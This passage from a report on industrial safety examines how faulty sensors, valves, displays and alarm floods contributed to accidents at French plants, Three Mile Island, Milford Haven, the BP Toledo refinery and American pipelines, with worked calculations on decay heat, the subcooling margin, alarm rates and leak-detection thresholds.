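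Better design may offer a remedy even for typing mistakes. In July 2007 a refinery operator wanted to reduce a valve's opening from 20 to 19.5 per cent but entered a figure below 10. The change in air flow shut down a compressor and then the whole unit, and the refinery burned off hydrocarbons in its flare for about six hours. The company then instructed operators to use arrow buttons, which moved the valve in small steps, instead of typing a number. A software limit on the size of each change would give stronger protection, since operators would not have to remember the instruction.

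Other cases stemmed more from how companies organised the work. In 1999 an operator at a salt electrolysis plant did not hear a high-level alarm because he was busy in another unit. Liquid sodium overflowed from the tank and exploded on contact with snow. Such absences were common. In a 2002 HSE survey of 107 British sites, cited by the French Ministry of Ecology, 37 per cent of control rooms were not always staffed. In 90 per cent of the rest, the operator often left to do other jobs. After the sodium explosion, the company connected the transfer to the alarms so that protection no longer depended on someone hearing them.

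Much of the conflict between the British and French figures therefore arises because they measure different things. HSE looked for the stage at which the main fault arose, while the French figure of 63 per cent describes what went wrong immediately before or during the accident. An alarm that an engineer left out can lead to an operator's failure years later.

### Valves, pumps and other actuators

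BARPI, the ministry's office for analysing industrial risks, runs the ARIA database. Its *Accidentologie des automatismes industriels Partie 3/3* (2020) completes the French series. It covers 326 accidents from 1992 to 2018, including 28 outside France, in which an actuator caused the accident, made it worse or was missing. Valves made up 36 per cent of the equipment involved and pumps 12 per cent. A hazardous or polluting substance escaped in 77 per cent of the cases.

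An actuator can fail because it receives a wrong command or carries out a correct one wrongly. In a 1994 accident, a fault in a controller's program caused a valve to open when the controller was reset. Ammonia leaked out while other work was under way and injured three workers, one of whom died. In a 1996 accident, an air-powered valve moved to the opposite position from the one the control logic commanded because somebody had swapped the hoses that operated it. The resulting explosion killed one person. The company then installed displays of valve positions based on switches at the ends of the valves' travel.

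Such displays help only if they are accurate. In January 2009 a refinery valve was supposed to keep petrol and heating oil apart while both flowed to storage sites. The French Ministry of Ecology records that the valve had not closed properly and that the control room received wrong information about this. The resulting mixture was 17 per cent petrol, which lowered the heating oil's flashpoint, the temperature at which its vapour can catch fire, from 55°C to 22°C. Distributors delivered 2,600 cubic metres of the mixture to more than 2,000 customers.

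All six fatal accidents in BARPI's sample happened between 1992 and 1998. At the same rate, there would have been about 17 more over the following 20 years, so their absence is unlikely to be due to chance. Plants may have become safer, but the early database may also have recorded serious accidents more completely than minor ones. The average number of actuator accidents a year rose from 2005 and fell from 2012. BARPI suggests that companies first installed more automatic actuators and later made them more reliable. This explanation is hard to test without knowing how many actuators were in use.

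### Where the faults came from

The studies' root causes provide a better comparison with HSE's results, though the categories do not match exactly.

| Analysis | Specification and design | Operation and maintenance | How the figures count causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, 34 incidents | 59% | 15%, with another 20% from later changes | One primary cause per incident |
| French study of sensors | At most 31% | 60–90% | Shares of root causes, varying by sector |
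| French study of control systems and operators | 45% | 46% | Shares of 314 root causes in 275 accidents |
| French study of actuators | 43% | 45% for checks and maintenance; 45% for procedures and training | An accident can have several causes |

HSE's 44 per cent covers only specification, while the 45 per cent in the French study of control systems also includes programming, screen design and the choice of equipment, so the similarity is a coincidence. The closest British equivalent to the French figure is 59 per cent, which combines specification with design and implementation.

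Operation and maintenance account for a much larger share in France, probably partly because the French analysts could record several causes for the same accident. Maintenance staff often miss a chance to correct a design fault, as happened with the gas detector's cards, and HSE's headline figures leave out these secondary causes. The samples also differ, since chemical plants supplied 54 per cent of the French accidents involving control systems, while HSE included many kinds of machinery.

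The differences between components are easier to explain. Sensors touch dirty, hot or corrosive materials, and mechanical ones wear out, so their accuracy depends heavily on maintenance. Software does not wear out, so its faults usually date from when somebody wrote, configured or changed it. Regular proof tests can find a drifting transmitter or a seized valve, but they are much less likely to find a mistake in the specification if they are based on it. The propane alarm, for example, could have passed a test by sounding at its set pressure, even though the relief valves would already have opened.

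## Three Mile Island and the indications that misled its operators

The French analysts found that operators who misjudged a situation had often lacked some piece of information. The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania had hundreds of indications in front of them on 28 March 1979. A valve had stuck open and water was escaping from the reactor's cooling system, but a lamp on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, and a level gauge suggested that the system held too much water. The operators cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

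Two official inquiries followed. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. *Three Mile Island*, Rogovin and Frampton's report of the NRC inquiry, reconstructs the accident from computer output, charts, logs and the operators' statements. Rogovin and Frampton label their own interpretations, because the records often fit more than one.

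### How water cools the reactor

In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps push water through the hot core, then through steam generators and back. This water, the coolant, is at about 600°F (316°C), but it stays liquid because its pressure is around 2,155 psi. In the steam generators it heats a separate supply of water, called feedwater, through the walls of thousands of tubes. The feedwater boils, and the steam drives a turbine.

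The pressurizer is a tall tank joined to the coolant loop by a pipe. It holds water at the bottom and steam at the top, and in normal operation it is the only part of the loop that contains steam. Electric heaters boil a little more water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses some steam to lower it. The steam also acts as a cushion when the coolant warms and expands, pushing water into the pressurizer and raising the water level there.

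At Three Mile Island, no instrument measured the water level in the core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer. This method works as long as the rest of the loop is full of liquid.

A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opens if the pressure gets too high and discharges steam through a pipe into a drain tank. If the relief valve leaks or sticks, operators can close a second valve in the same line, the block valve.

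A reactor core keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, because the reaction's radioactive products continue to decay. Rogovin and Frampton put this decay heat at about 160 megawatts immediately after shutdown, 33 after an hour and 15 after ten hours. The core therefore still needs cooling water long after the control rods have stopped the reaction.

### The sequence of events

At 4 a.m. Unit 2 was running at 97 to 98 per cent of full power. A foreman and two other workers were trying to clear a plug of resin in a unit that purified feedwater. Water probably got into a compressed-air line and closed some valves, although the investigators never settled this. The feedwater pumps tripped, and the turbine tripped about a second later.

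The coolant's pressure rose because there was too little feedwater to carry heat away. The relief valve opened after three seconds, at 2,255 psi, and the reactor tripped after eight, at 2,355 psi. The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stayed open.

| Time since the turbine trip | What was really happening | What the instruments showed | What the operators concluded |
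|---|---|---|---|
| From about 13 seconds | Coolant was escaping through the relief valve | The valve's lamp had gone out | The valve had closed |
| First 8 minutes | No emergency feedwater reached the steam generators | The pumps were running, but lamps showed two closed valves | Water was flowing |
| 2 to 6 minutes | The coolant was approaching its boiling point | Pressure was falling and pressurizer level rising | The system held too much water |
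| 25 and 80 minutes | Steam was still leaving through the relief valve | The discharge pipe was at about 285°F | The pipe was still hot from earlier |
| 73 to 100 minutes | The main pumps were moving a mixture of steam and water | The pumps vibrated and their flow was low | The pumps needed to stop before they broke |
| After about 2 hours | The upper part of the core was uncovered | A coolant temperature gauge was at the top of its scale | Nothing that revealed the dry core |

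### A lamp for the command

The relief valve opened when the control system sent current to a solenoid, an electromagnet that worked a small pilot valve. The lamp on the panel was lit only when the solenoid had current. Once the pressure had dropped, the control system cut the current and the lamp went out, but the valve stayed open.

The lamp gave an indication of command, which shows the signal sent to the equipment, whereas an indication of state shows what the equipment has done. The two agree as long as the equipment works. They can differ when a valve jams, so an indication of command is least useful in that situation, when operators most need to know the valve's position.

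The NRC has described the lamp's effect in two slightly different ways. It wrote in an older backgrounder that there was no clear signal that the valve was open, and on a later page that instruments indicated to the staff that the valve was closed. The older wording is closer to what the panel showed, because the operators inferred from a dark lamp that the valve was closed.

When the unit was new, it had no indicator for this valve. In March 1978 the valve opened after a loss of electrical power, and the company then added the lamp. A switch on the valve, or a sensor that detected flow in the discharge pipe, would also have given a correct indication if the valve jammed.

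The same crew had just handled another doubtful indication well. According to Rogovin and Frampton, in the first seconds one meter did not show that a turbine throttle valve had closed, but the operators could see on the main panel that the governor valves, which also cut off the steam, had closed. They then tripped the turbine by hand to make sure. The doubtful meter reading had given them a reason to look for a second indication. The relief valve's lamp was dark, as they expected, so they had no such reason to check further.

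### Why the level rose as the water escaped

A leak in most parts of the loop would lower the water level in the pressurizer, but this leak was at the top of the pressurizer and raised it. As steam escaped through the open valve, the pressure above the water dropped, and water flowed in from the rest of the loop.

Boiling then made this much worse. As the pressure fell, so did the temperature at which the coolant would boil, and steam began to form elsewhere in the loop about six minutes into the accident. At 1,350 psi, boiling water has a density of about 43.6 pounds per cubic foot and steam about 3.2:

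43.6 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 14

Each cubic foot of water that boils becomes about 14 cubic feet of steam and pushes about 13 cubic feet of water out of the way. The pressurizer, with its space for steam, was the easiest place for that water to go. It had a volume of about 1,500 cubic feet, roughly half of it steam in normal operation:

750 ÷ 13 ≈ 58 cubic feet

The coolant had a total volume of more than 10,000 cubic feet, and boiling less than 1 per cent of it could fill the pressurizer to the top. The level gauge accurately measured the water in the pressurizer throughout, but the operators used it to judge the water in the core. At Texas City, by contrast, the transmitter gave a false level for the vessel it was attached to.

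The water level also stayed high because the pipe between the pressurizer and the loop dipped, like the bend under a sink. This meant the pressurizer could stay full of water while steam collected in the rest of the system.

### Cutting back the injection

About two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which replace coolant lost through a leak. Two of them delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. Around two and a half minutes later, the operators stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Edward Frederick, one of the two operators at the panel, told the Kemeny Commission that the rapidly rising water level in the pressurizer had made him think the injection was excessive.

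The operators' training had taught them to avoid letting the pressurizer fill with water, or "going solid". Liquid water hardly compresses, so without a cushion of steam, a small rise in temperature or a little extra water can make the pressure jump enough to damage the system. This fear was reasonable in normal operation, but during a leak a full pressurizer is much less dangerous than a dry core.

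The pressure kept falling, which was a clue that the operators had the wrong diagnosis. Pumping 1,000 gallons a minute into a nearly full closed system should have raised it. The emergency procedure for a leak described a loss of coolant in which pressure and pressurizer level fell together, so it did not help the operators weigh the two readings against each other.

A rough mass balance shows how far the throttled flow fell short. About 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the coolant, escaped in the 142 minutes before somebody closed the block valve:

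32,000 ÷ 142 ≈ 225 gallons a minute

Less than 100 gallons a minute was going into the system, which had a net loss of at least 125 gallons a minute. To lower the pressurizer level, the operators were also draining coolant through the letdown line, which normally removes a small flow for purification.

The reactor's heat output provides a second estimate of how much water it needed. An hour after shutdown, the core was producing 33 megawatts, and removing that heat by boiling cold water would have taken about 200 gallons a minute. The steam generators removed much of the heat while the main pumps ran, but once circulation stopped, the core depended almost entirely on injected water. The full injection flow would have been about five times the requirement. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling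 on during its early stages.

### Closed valves on the feedwater lines

The plant's three emergency feedwater pumps all started within a second of the main pumps' failure, but a valve on each of the two lines to the steam generators was closed. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, listed the closed valves first among six human, design and mechanical failures that led to the core damage.

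Lamps in the control room correctly showed that both valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag hung over one lamp, and nobody has explained why the operators missed the other. The operators checked that the pumps were running, but this showed only that water could flow if the valves were open. HSE's advice to monitor cooling water by measuring its flow, rather than by checking whether the pump is running, applies here.

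The absence of flow did not look suspicious at first either, because there would have been a delay even in a plant that was working normally. Separate automatic valves on the same lines would open only when the pumps reached 875 psi and the water in the steam generators dropped to 30 inches.

After eight minutes an operator noticed the lamps and opened the valves. Workers had closed them two days earlier to test the pumps and probably never reopened them, though the Kemeny Commission could not rule out that somebody had closed them later. The test routine disabled both lines, although one can be tested without disabling the other. The result was a common-cause failure much like those at Buncefield and Lawrence.

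The Kemeny Commission found that the eight minutes without feedwater did not significantly affect the outcome but added to the confusion. The operators were occupied with the feedwater when the coolant started to boil.

### The drain tank and the alarms

The drain tank was the obvious place to look for steam escaping through the relief valve, and its pressure, temperature and level were all rising. But the gauges were on a panel behind the main one, out of sight of an operator at the console. About 15 minutes into the accident, the pressure burst the tank's rupture disc, and the tank began releasing steam and spilling water onto the reactor building floor.

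After the disc burst, the tank's pressure dropped again, so anyone who went round the panel later would have found an unremarkable reading. No chart recorded the earlier rise. The gauge worked but was inconveniently placed, so it was useful for only about a quarter of an hour, when the operators had least time to walk over to it.

More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, told the Kemeny Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. A computer also printed each alarm, but the alarms came faster than it could print them. The printout at times ran more than an hour late, so its newest line could describe plant conditions that had since changed.

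### How the core became uncovered

For more than an hour, the open valve did little harm to the fuel. The four main pumps kept driving coolant through the core, and although more and more of it was steam, it still removed enough heat. The steam also made the pumps shake, so to protect them the operators stopped two after 73 minutes and the other two after 100. They expected the water to keep circulating by itself, as hot water rises and cooler water sinks, but steam had collected at the high points of the loop and blocked the flow.

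The water in the reactor then settled and began to boil away, exposing the top of the core. The metal tubes around the fuel overheated and reacted with the steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat.

Several temperature instruments reached their limits just as they became important. The console's gauge for coolant leaving the core stopped at 620°F and its gauge for coolant returning stopped at 520°F. With the first stuck at the top of its scale and the second at the bottom, the displayed average was

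(620 + 520) ÷ 2 = 570°F

which is an ordinary temperature for a reactor that has recently shut down. Neither coolant temperature was anywhere near 570°F.

Fifty-two temperature sensors, called thermocouples, sat just above the fuel. The computer printed question marks for any reading above 700°F. Later that morning technicians measured the sensors' voltages directly. Some corresponded to more than 2,000°F and others to only about 200°F. Supervisors found the spread implausible and did not trust the readings, although a core that was partly dry and partly under water would produce such a spread.

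At 6:22 a.m., a shift supervisor who had recently arrived suspected a leak and had the block valve closed. The relief valve had been open for two hours and 22 minutes. Closing the block valve stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water. The recovery was not yet complete, and the restart of a main pump followed at 2.9 hours and injection at 3.3 hours. Rogovin and Frampton analysed an alternative sequence without these two steps.

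Engineers learned how bad the damage was only years later, when they got cameras and tools into the reactor in the 1980s. They found that about half the core had melted and that roughly 20 tonnes had run to the bottom of the steel vessel. The vessel held, and little radioactive material escaped from the site.

### What the subcooling margin would have shown

The operators had gauges for the coolant's pressure and temperature. Together with a steam table, which lists the boiling point of water at each pressure, these are enough to calculate the subcooling margin:

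subcooling margin = Tsat(p) − T

Tsat(p) is the saturation temperature, the boiling point at the measured pressure p, and T is the measured coolant temperature. If the margin is 40°F, the coolant could get 40°F hotter before boiling. At zero, it is boiling. A negative margin means the sensor is surrounded by steam hotter than the boiling point, and steam cannot stay that hot where there is plenty of water.

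The following values use approximate readings for the coolant leaving the core.

| Time | Pressure | Boiling point | Coolant temperature | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2,155 psi | 647°F | about 605°F | about 42°F |
| 6 minutes | 1,350 psi | 584°F | about 584°F | about 0 |
| Just before the block valve closed | about 700 psi | 505°F | 620°F or more | −115°F or lower |

By the time the injection pumps started, at roughly 1,600 psi, the fall in pressure had lowered the coolant's boiling point by almost 40 degrees. The operators throttled the injection a few minutes later, shortly before the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point disappeared. If the panel had displayed this margin beside the pressurizer's level, they would have seen that the system was close to boiling, and they could not safely have taken a rising level as proof that the core was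 covered.

The last row is even clearer, and it does not depend on the exact pressure. Water can be liquid at 620°F only above about 1,770 psi, and the pressure was far below this. The temperature gauge, even stuck at the top of its scale, was therefore enough to show that superheated steam was coming from the core. Steam becomes superheated only after it has passed over fuel with no water around it.

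For most of the two and a quarter hours between those last two readings, the margin would have been less informative. Boiling water stays at its boiling point whether the system is nine-tenths full or half full, so the margin would have stayed near zero as the coolant drained away. That could warn the operators not to reduce the injection, but they would have needed a level instrument in the reactor vessel to see how much water was left.

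None of the operators at the console did the calculation. It required reading two gauges and a printed table while many alarms were sounding, and the operators had no reason to do it as long as they believed the system was too full. Regulators later required plants to display the margin automatically.

### The same pattern at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. There too, a feedwater problem came first, the pressure fell, the injection pumps started and the pressurizer's level rose. The operators stopped the injection. After about 20 minutes, they worked out that the relief valve was open. They then closed the block valve, and the core was undamaged.

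They were quicker than the crew at Three Mile Island, but they also had a much easier reactor to deal with, since it had been running at only 9 per cent of full power. If decay heat is proportional to the power beforehand, the equivalent figure just after shutdown would be

160 × 9 ÷ 97 ≈ 15 megawatts

Three Mile Island produced that much heat ten hours after it shut down. The coolant at Davis-Besse would therefore have boiled away far more slowly.

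In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core. He recommended telling operators to leave the injection running until the pressure had recovered and the coolant was safely below its boiling point, which amounts to a rule based on the subcooling margin. Others in the company worried that this would make the system go solid. The company had still not resolved the question when the accident happened, and the operators at Three Mile Island had received no new instruction.

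The NRC had also investigated the Davis-Besse event but did not warn other plants that operators might stop the injection too soon. Both organisations mostly treated the event as a valve fault.

### Whether the lamp caused the accident

Short accounts of Three Mile Island often blame the lamp, and there is a good case for this. The operators looked at it, and if it had shown an open valve, they would probably have closed the block valve within minutes. Very little coolant would have escaped by then. The lamp therefore counts as an interface failure under the test used here, because a clear display would probably have prevented the accident.

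Besides the lamp, the operators had the temperature of the valve's discharge pipe, which they requested from the computer. It was about 285°F after 25 minutes and about 283°F after 80. An emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, told the Kemeny Commission that he attributed the high temperature to heat left over from the valve's first, legitimate opening.

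Two things made that explanation easier to believe. The pipe had been warm for some time before the accident. Rogovin and Frampton note that a safety valve, or possibly the relief valve itself, was already leaking, and the crew had become used to readings near 200°F. The pipe was also much cooler than one might expect with steam at over 600°F entering it. Steam that expands to a low pressure cools to roughly the boiling point at that pressure. At only 38 psi, that is 285°F, so a fully open valve could produce that reading.

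The temperature trend was better evidence than any single reading. A pipe with only leftover heat cools down, but the relief valve's discharge pipe had lost only about two degrees in 55 minutes. Over the same period, the discharge pipes of the two neighbouring safety valves had cooled by more than 50 degrees. An operator who had compared the two sets of readings would have had strong grounds to close the block valve an hour before anyone did.

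The operators reduced the injection because the pressurizer's level was rising and they had been taught to avoid going solid, not because of the lamp. The crew at Davis-Besse also stopped the injection when the level rose. If the operators at Three Mile Island had left the injection on, the stuck valve would have caused only a flooded drain tank and a long clean-up, even if nobody had found it for hours.

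The Kemeny Commission found that the operators' actions were the main factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident, and traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, the failure to learn from earlier events and the design of the control room. This seems fairer than blaming the lamp or the crew alone, because either a correct lamp or a sound rule about injection would probably have saved the core. The rule would have protected against more kinds of leak, since the lamp concerned only one valve. Operators can also overlook a correct lamp, as they did that morning with the lamps for the feedwater valves.

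## Screens and alarms that hid the problem at Milford Haven and Toledo

Some important gauges at Three Mile Island were behind the main panel, and the relief valve's lamp showed only the command sent to the valve. Operators with a modern control system can call up any reading from their chairs, but a screen shows only a small part of the plant at once. The flow into a vessel may be on one page, the flow out on another (as at Texas City) and the level on a third. To find out whether the vessel is overfilling, an operator must first suspect it, then find the pages and compare the readings. An overview display puts the important flows and levels side by side.

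Alarms can direct the operator to the right display page when a few arrive at a time, but when hundreds arrive, most with the same priority, the operator can't tell which to deal with first. The French Ministry of Ecology found that screens and other operator interfaces played a part in 41 per cent of the 275 control-system failures it examined, or about 113 accidents.

### The vessel that filled at Milford Haven

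On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. Operators spent about five hours trying to steady the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

The unit included a debutaniser, a column that separates butane from petrol. During the disturbance, the column's liquid level fell and its outlet valve closed. The valve should have reopened when liquid returned. The control system showed it as open, but it had stuck shut.

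The column filled until its relief valves opened and sent liquid towards the flare, where the refinery burned waste gas. A drum on the way was meant to catch any liquid, but it filled too. Liquid then entered a corroded pipe that was not designed to carry it, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that the control room screens gave no overview of the process and that there were too many alarms for the operators to respond effectively. Two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion.

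The operators most needed an overview because the valve indication was false. A mass balance would have shown that the column was filling, but no single screen compared the flows for them. HSE recommended that overview displays include mass or volume balances where appropriate.

### A day of upsets at Toledo

On 20 September 2022, operators at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, overfilled a vessel with naphtha, a flammable liquid made from crude oil. The vessel normally held only gas. Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, were draining the vessel when naphtha vapour caught fire and killed them. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the accident to a small upset the evening before.

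The refinery's crude tower separated crude oil by boiling point. Naphtha left the top as vapour, condensed and collected in an accumulator drum, where any water settled beneath it. The naphtha could then go to a hydrotreater, to a gas plant that used it to wash sulphur compounds out of fuel gas, or to storage.

That summer BP had replaced the instrument that measured the water in the accumulator drum. Because of its calibration, the new instrument read 69 per cent, instead of 100, when water began to spill into the naphtha outlet. Nobody told the operators. On the evening of 19 September the reading climbed to 69 per cent and stayed there. Water was already overflowing, but the level looked steady, with room to spare.

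The water upset the gas plant and raised the pressure in the heat exchangers that supplied the hydrotreater. The next morning a relief valve there opened and closed so rapidly that it shook the pipework, and at 8:12 a small drain pipe broke off. The escaping naphtha did not ignite, but the refinery had to shut down the hydrotreater and bypass the gas plant.

The bypass was incomplete, so gas could still flow through the plant as well as around it. This left an open path from the plant's absorber tower to the fuel gas drum, which mixed gas from across the refinery and fed it to the furnaces and boilers. Meanwhile the crude tower kept running, and its naphtha could go only to storage.

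| Time (p.m.) | What happened in the plant | What people in the control room did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| 4:56 to 5:10 | The supply of light crude oil dropped to zero | An operator cut it to reduce the amount of naphtha |
| 5:40 | The accumulator drum reached 89 per cent | Operators looked for somewhere to send the naphtha and opened the valve to the gas plant |
| 6:09 | Naphtha began to overflow from the absorber tower into the fuel gas drum | The drum's high-level alarm followed at 6:10 |
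| 6:16 | The liquid was above the range of the drum's sight glass | An operator radioed for workers to check the drum, then told them to drain it |
| 6:20 | Naphtha reached the first furnace | Reports of smoke began to arrive by radio |
| 6:27 | Naphtha was still flowing | The refinery coordinator ordered a shutdown of the whole refinery |
| 6:39 | A detector beside the drum measured enough gas to burn | The detector's alarm did not work in the control room |
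| 6:46 | The vapour ignited | Nobody there knew that the brothers were draining naphtha onto the ground |
| 7:04 | The fire was burning | An operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve |

The operators had sent naphtha to the gas plant on purpose. The level in the accumulator drum had risen from 65 to 89 per cent in under two minutes, and they feared that liquid would reach a compressor and trip it. One operator saw that a drum downstream of the gas plant was only 36 per cent full and thought the idle plant could hold the surplus.

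He did not know that the day shift had closed a valve at the bottom of the absorber tower. The naphtha could not reach the drum he intended, so it filled the tower and ran out through the gas inlet. The CSB thinks the tower would probably have overflowed even with the valve open, though more slowly, because the same thing had happened in 2019.

### What the drum's instruments showed

The workers outside thought the drum contained a solution of amine in water, which does not burn and was the liquid they usually found there. Two instruments could have corrected them. One used radar, which works the same way in any liquid. The other inferred the level from pressure and assumed a density of 0.998 relative to water. Naphtha's relative density is about 0.72, so when naphtha filled the measured range the second instrument should have shown:

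0.72 ÷ 0.998 ≈ 72 per cent

It levelled off at about 67 per cent, while the radar showed the range as full. The two readings would have agreed if the liquid had been water-based, so the difference was good evidence of naphtha, but the control system did not compare them. The refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, has since added an alarm for differences of more than 10 per cent.

Draining the drum made the display more misleading. When workers opened a small valve at the pressure-based instrument, its reading dropped to zero, as if the drum were emptying. A configuration error had also disabled the gas detector's alarm in the control room. The detector's reading still appeared on a screen, but someone would have had to be looking at it at the right moment.

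### How many alarms a person can answer

The CSB treats 10 alarms in 10 minutes as the most that a person can respond to effectively. That leaves a minute to read each alarm, work out its cause and act. At Milford Haven the interval was much shorter:

11 × 60 ÷ 275 = 2.4 seconds

The alarms came at 25 times the benchmark rate. Even if the two operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have had only 4.8 seconds per alarm. At one alarm a minute each, they could have answered 22 of the 275, or 8 per cent.

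If they had picked those 22 at random, they would have had a 92 per cent chance of missing any particular alarm. Operators don't choose at random, and a single fault can set off many alarms that need only one response, but HSE's typical figure of one miss in ten would still be far too low here.

The Toledo flood was slower but lasted nearly 12 hours. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the system recorded 3,712 alarms:

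719 × 60 ÷ 3,712 ≈ 11.6 seconds

Alarms averaged about 52 every 10 minutes. One operator normally ran the crude tower, the hydrotreater and the gas plant, and a second came in to help that night. Some alarms also stayed on too long to be useful, as at Texas City. The crude tower's high-pressure alarm sounded from about 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., while the pressure repeatedly rose far enough to open relief valves.

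The refinery judged its alarm system by a monthly average, which can conceal a day like this. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods:

3,712 ÷ 4,320 ≈ 0.86

If no other alarm had sounded all month, the monthly average would have been less than one alarm every 10 minutes. The CSB asked the refinery to analyse individual alarm floods as well. The CSB has since closed the recommendation because Ohio Refining Company now checks for floods daily and follows up whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

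### Whether fewer alarms would have been enough

At Milford Haven, the system would have had to suppress 253 of the 275 alarms to bring them down to a rate that two people could manage. Even if it had kept the right 22, the operators would have known that the column and the flare drum were too full, but the screen would still have shown the column's outlet valve as open. To find out what was wrong, they needed to see how much liquid was entering and leaving the column. A display of those flows could also have helped much earlier, since the 275 alarms were counted over only the last 11 minutes of an upset that lasted about five hours.

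At Toledo, an operator noticed the alarm on the fuel gas drum and radioed for help within about six minutes, but workers drained the drum instead of stopping the flow into it. They drained vessels routinely, and the refinery had no instructions for a high level in this drum.

Draining could not solve the problem safely. More than 18,700 barrels of naphtha a day were flowing into the gas plant, but the drum's closed drain, which led to the flare system, could carry only about 9,800. A second drain led to the sewer and could carry another 15,600 when fully open, but one worker recalled opening it only two or three turns. Closing the valve to the gas plant would have stopped the flow.

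The CSB gives more weight to the flood of alarms, arguing that with fewer of them the operators might have recognised the overflow and stopped it. This is plausible, since they had about an hour between opening the valve and the fire, and in 2019 operators closed the same valve before naphtha reached the furnaces. With fewer alarms, the operators might also have turned their attention to the absorber tower before it overflowed. But they still would not have learned from the alarm list that the tower's bottom valve was closed or that the bypass led to the fuel gas drum.

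A simple balance of flows might not have been enough either. It would have shown naphtha accumulating in the gas plant at about 545 gallons a minute:

18,700 × 42 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 545

The operator expected naphtha to accumulate in the tower because he was using the plant for storage. He needed to know how soon the tower would fill and where the liquid would go next. The tower's level reading took about 14 minutes to reach 100 per cent. A display showing the closed outlet, the open bypass and the time left before the tower filled could have changed his decision, or at least led him back to the valve when the drum's alarm sounded.

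An automatic trip would have depended less on what he noticed. In early plans for the gas plant, the naphtha valve closed automatically when the level in the absorber tower was high. Project notes from 2016 called this "good design" but not necessary for protection, and the design team apparently removed it. The CSB believes the trip would have stopped the overflow. The new owner has limited how far the valve can open, which caps the flow at about 10,000 barrels a day, close to what the fuel gas drum's closed drain can carry.

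### Deciding when to stop

HSE's list of failings at Milford Haven includes attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. At Toledo, written rules gave every worker the right and responsibility to stop unsafe work, and qualified operators could shut down their units, but nobody used that authority in time.

About 25 minutes before the drain pipe broke, a worker warned repeatedly over the radio that the shaking would tear something apart. At 7:48 that morning, workers asked to bypass the shaking equipment. The refinery coordinator agreed at 7:55, a minute after a leak had started, and by then nobody could safely reach the bypass valve.

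In the afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting down the crude tower or putting it on circulation (recirculating the oil already in the tower without adding more), but decided against both. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it, and the CSB found no evidence that the night shift heard about the options. An operator on that shift later described the evening's trouble as a "normal upset".

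The CSB regards the authority to stop work as a last resort, because one person has to contradict a group in the middle of an emergency to use it. That person must also recognise the emergency, which is difficult when the readings that reveal it are scattered across several screens. Ohio Refining Company now has a procedure that lists the conditions in which operators must shut down the crude tower or put it on circulation. The tower's pressure had exceeded 38 psi twice before 11 a.m. on the day of the fire, and the CSB concludes that operators following the new procedure would have taken the tower out of normal operation before noon.

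## Leaks that pipeline control rooms missed

The operators at Toledo could radio for somebody to look at the drum, but a pipeline operator may be hundreds of kilometres from a leak and has to infer it from pressures and flows measured at scattered stations. In four American accidents between 1999 and 2023, the readings were abnormal for an hour or more, and the operators either kept the pumps running or restarted them.

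### How an operator infers a leak

The SCADA system polls the stations along a pipeline at set intervals. According to PHMSA's *Fact Sheet* on remote control centres, a station may instead send a reading when something changes, such as a valve's position.

When a pipe breaks, the pressure drops at the break, and the drop spreads both ways at the speed of sound in the liquid, roughly a kilometre a second. It reaches a station 50 kilometres away in about 50 seconds. The flow into the line then tends to rise, because the pumps meet less resistance, and the flow out falls. But pressures and flows also change when an operator starts a pump or switches a delivery to another customer, and a small leak may barely change them.

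Software can look for the missing liquid with the kind of mass balance described for Buncefield's tank. A tank has a gauge for its contents, but a pipeline doesn't, so the software has to estimate the change in the stored volume, ΔVstored, from pressure and temperature. Higher pressure squeezes slightly more liquid into the same pipe:

ΔVstored = V × Δp / K

V is the pipe's volume, Δp is the rise in average pressure and K is the liquid's resistance to compression. Suppose a pipeline 100 kilometres long holds 20,000 cubic metres of oil and carries 1,000 cubic metres an hour. If K is 15,000 bar, a pressure rise of 10 bar stores an extra 13 cubic metres. If a station has stopped reporting and the software misses the rise, those 13 cubic metres appear to have leaked.

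The software therefore needs a threshold below which it ignores an imbalance. Suppose ordinary errors in the hourly balance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cubic metres, or 1 per cent of the flow.

| Alarm threshold | Smallest leak caught within an hour | Time to catch a leak of 10% of the flow | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m³ | 2% of the flow | 12 minutes | 200 |
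| 30 m³ | 3% | 18 minutes | 12 |
| 40 m³ | 4% | 24 minutes | 0.3 |

After the Bellingham accident described below, Washington State required pipeline companies to be able to locate a leak of 8 per cent of maximum flow within 15 minutes. In the example, such a leak releases 20 cubic metres in that time, so the company would need the lowest threshold and would get about 200 false alarms a year.

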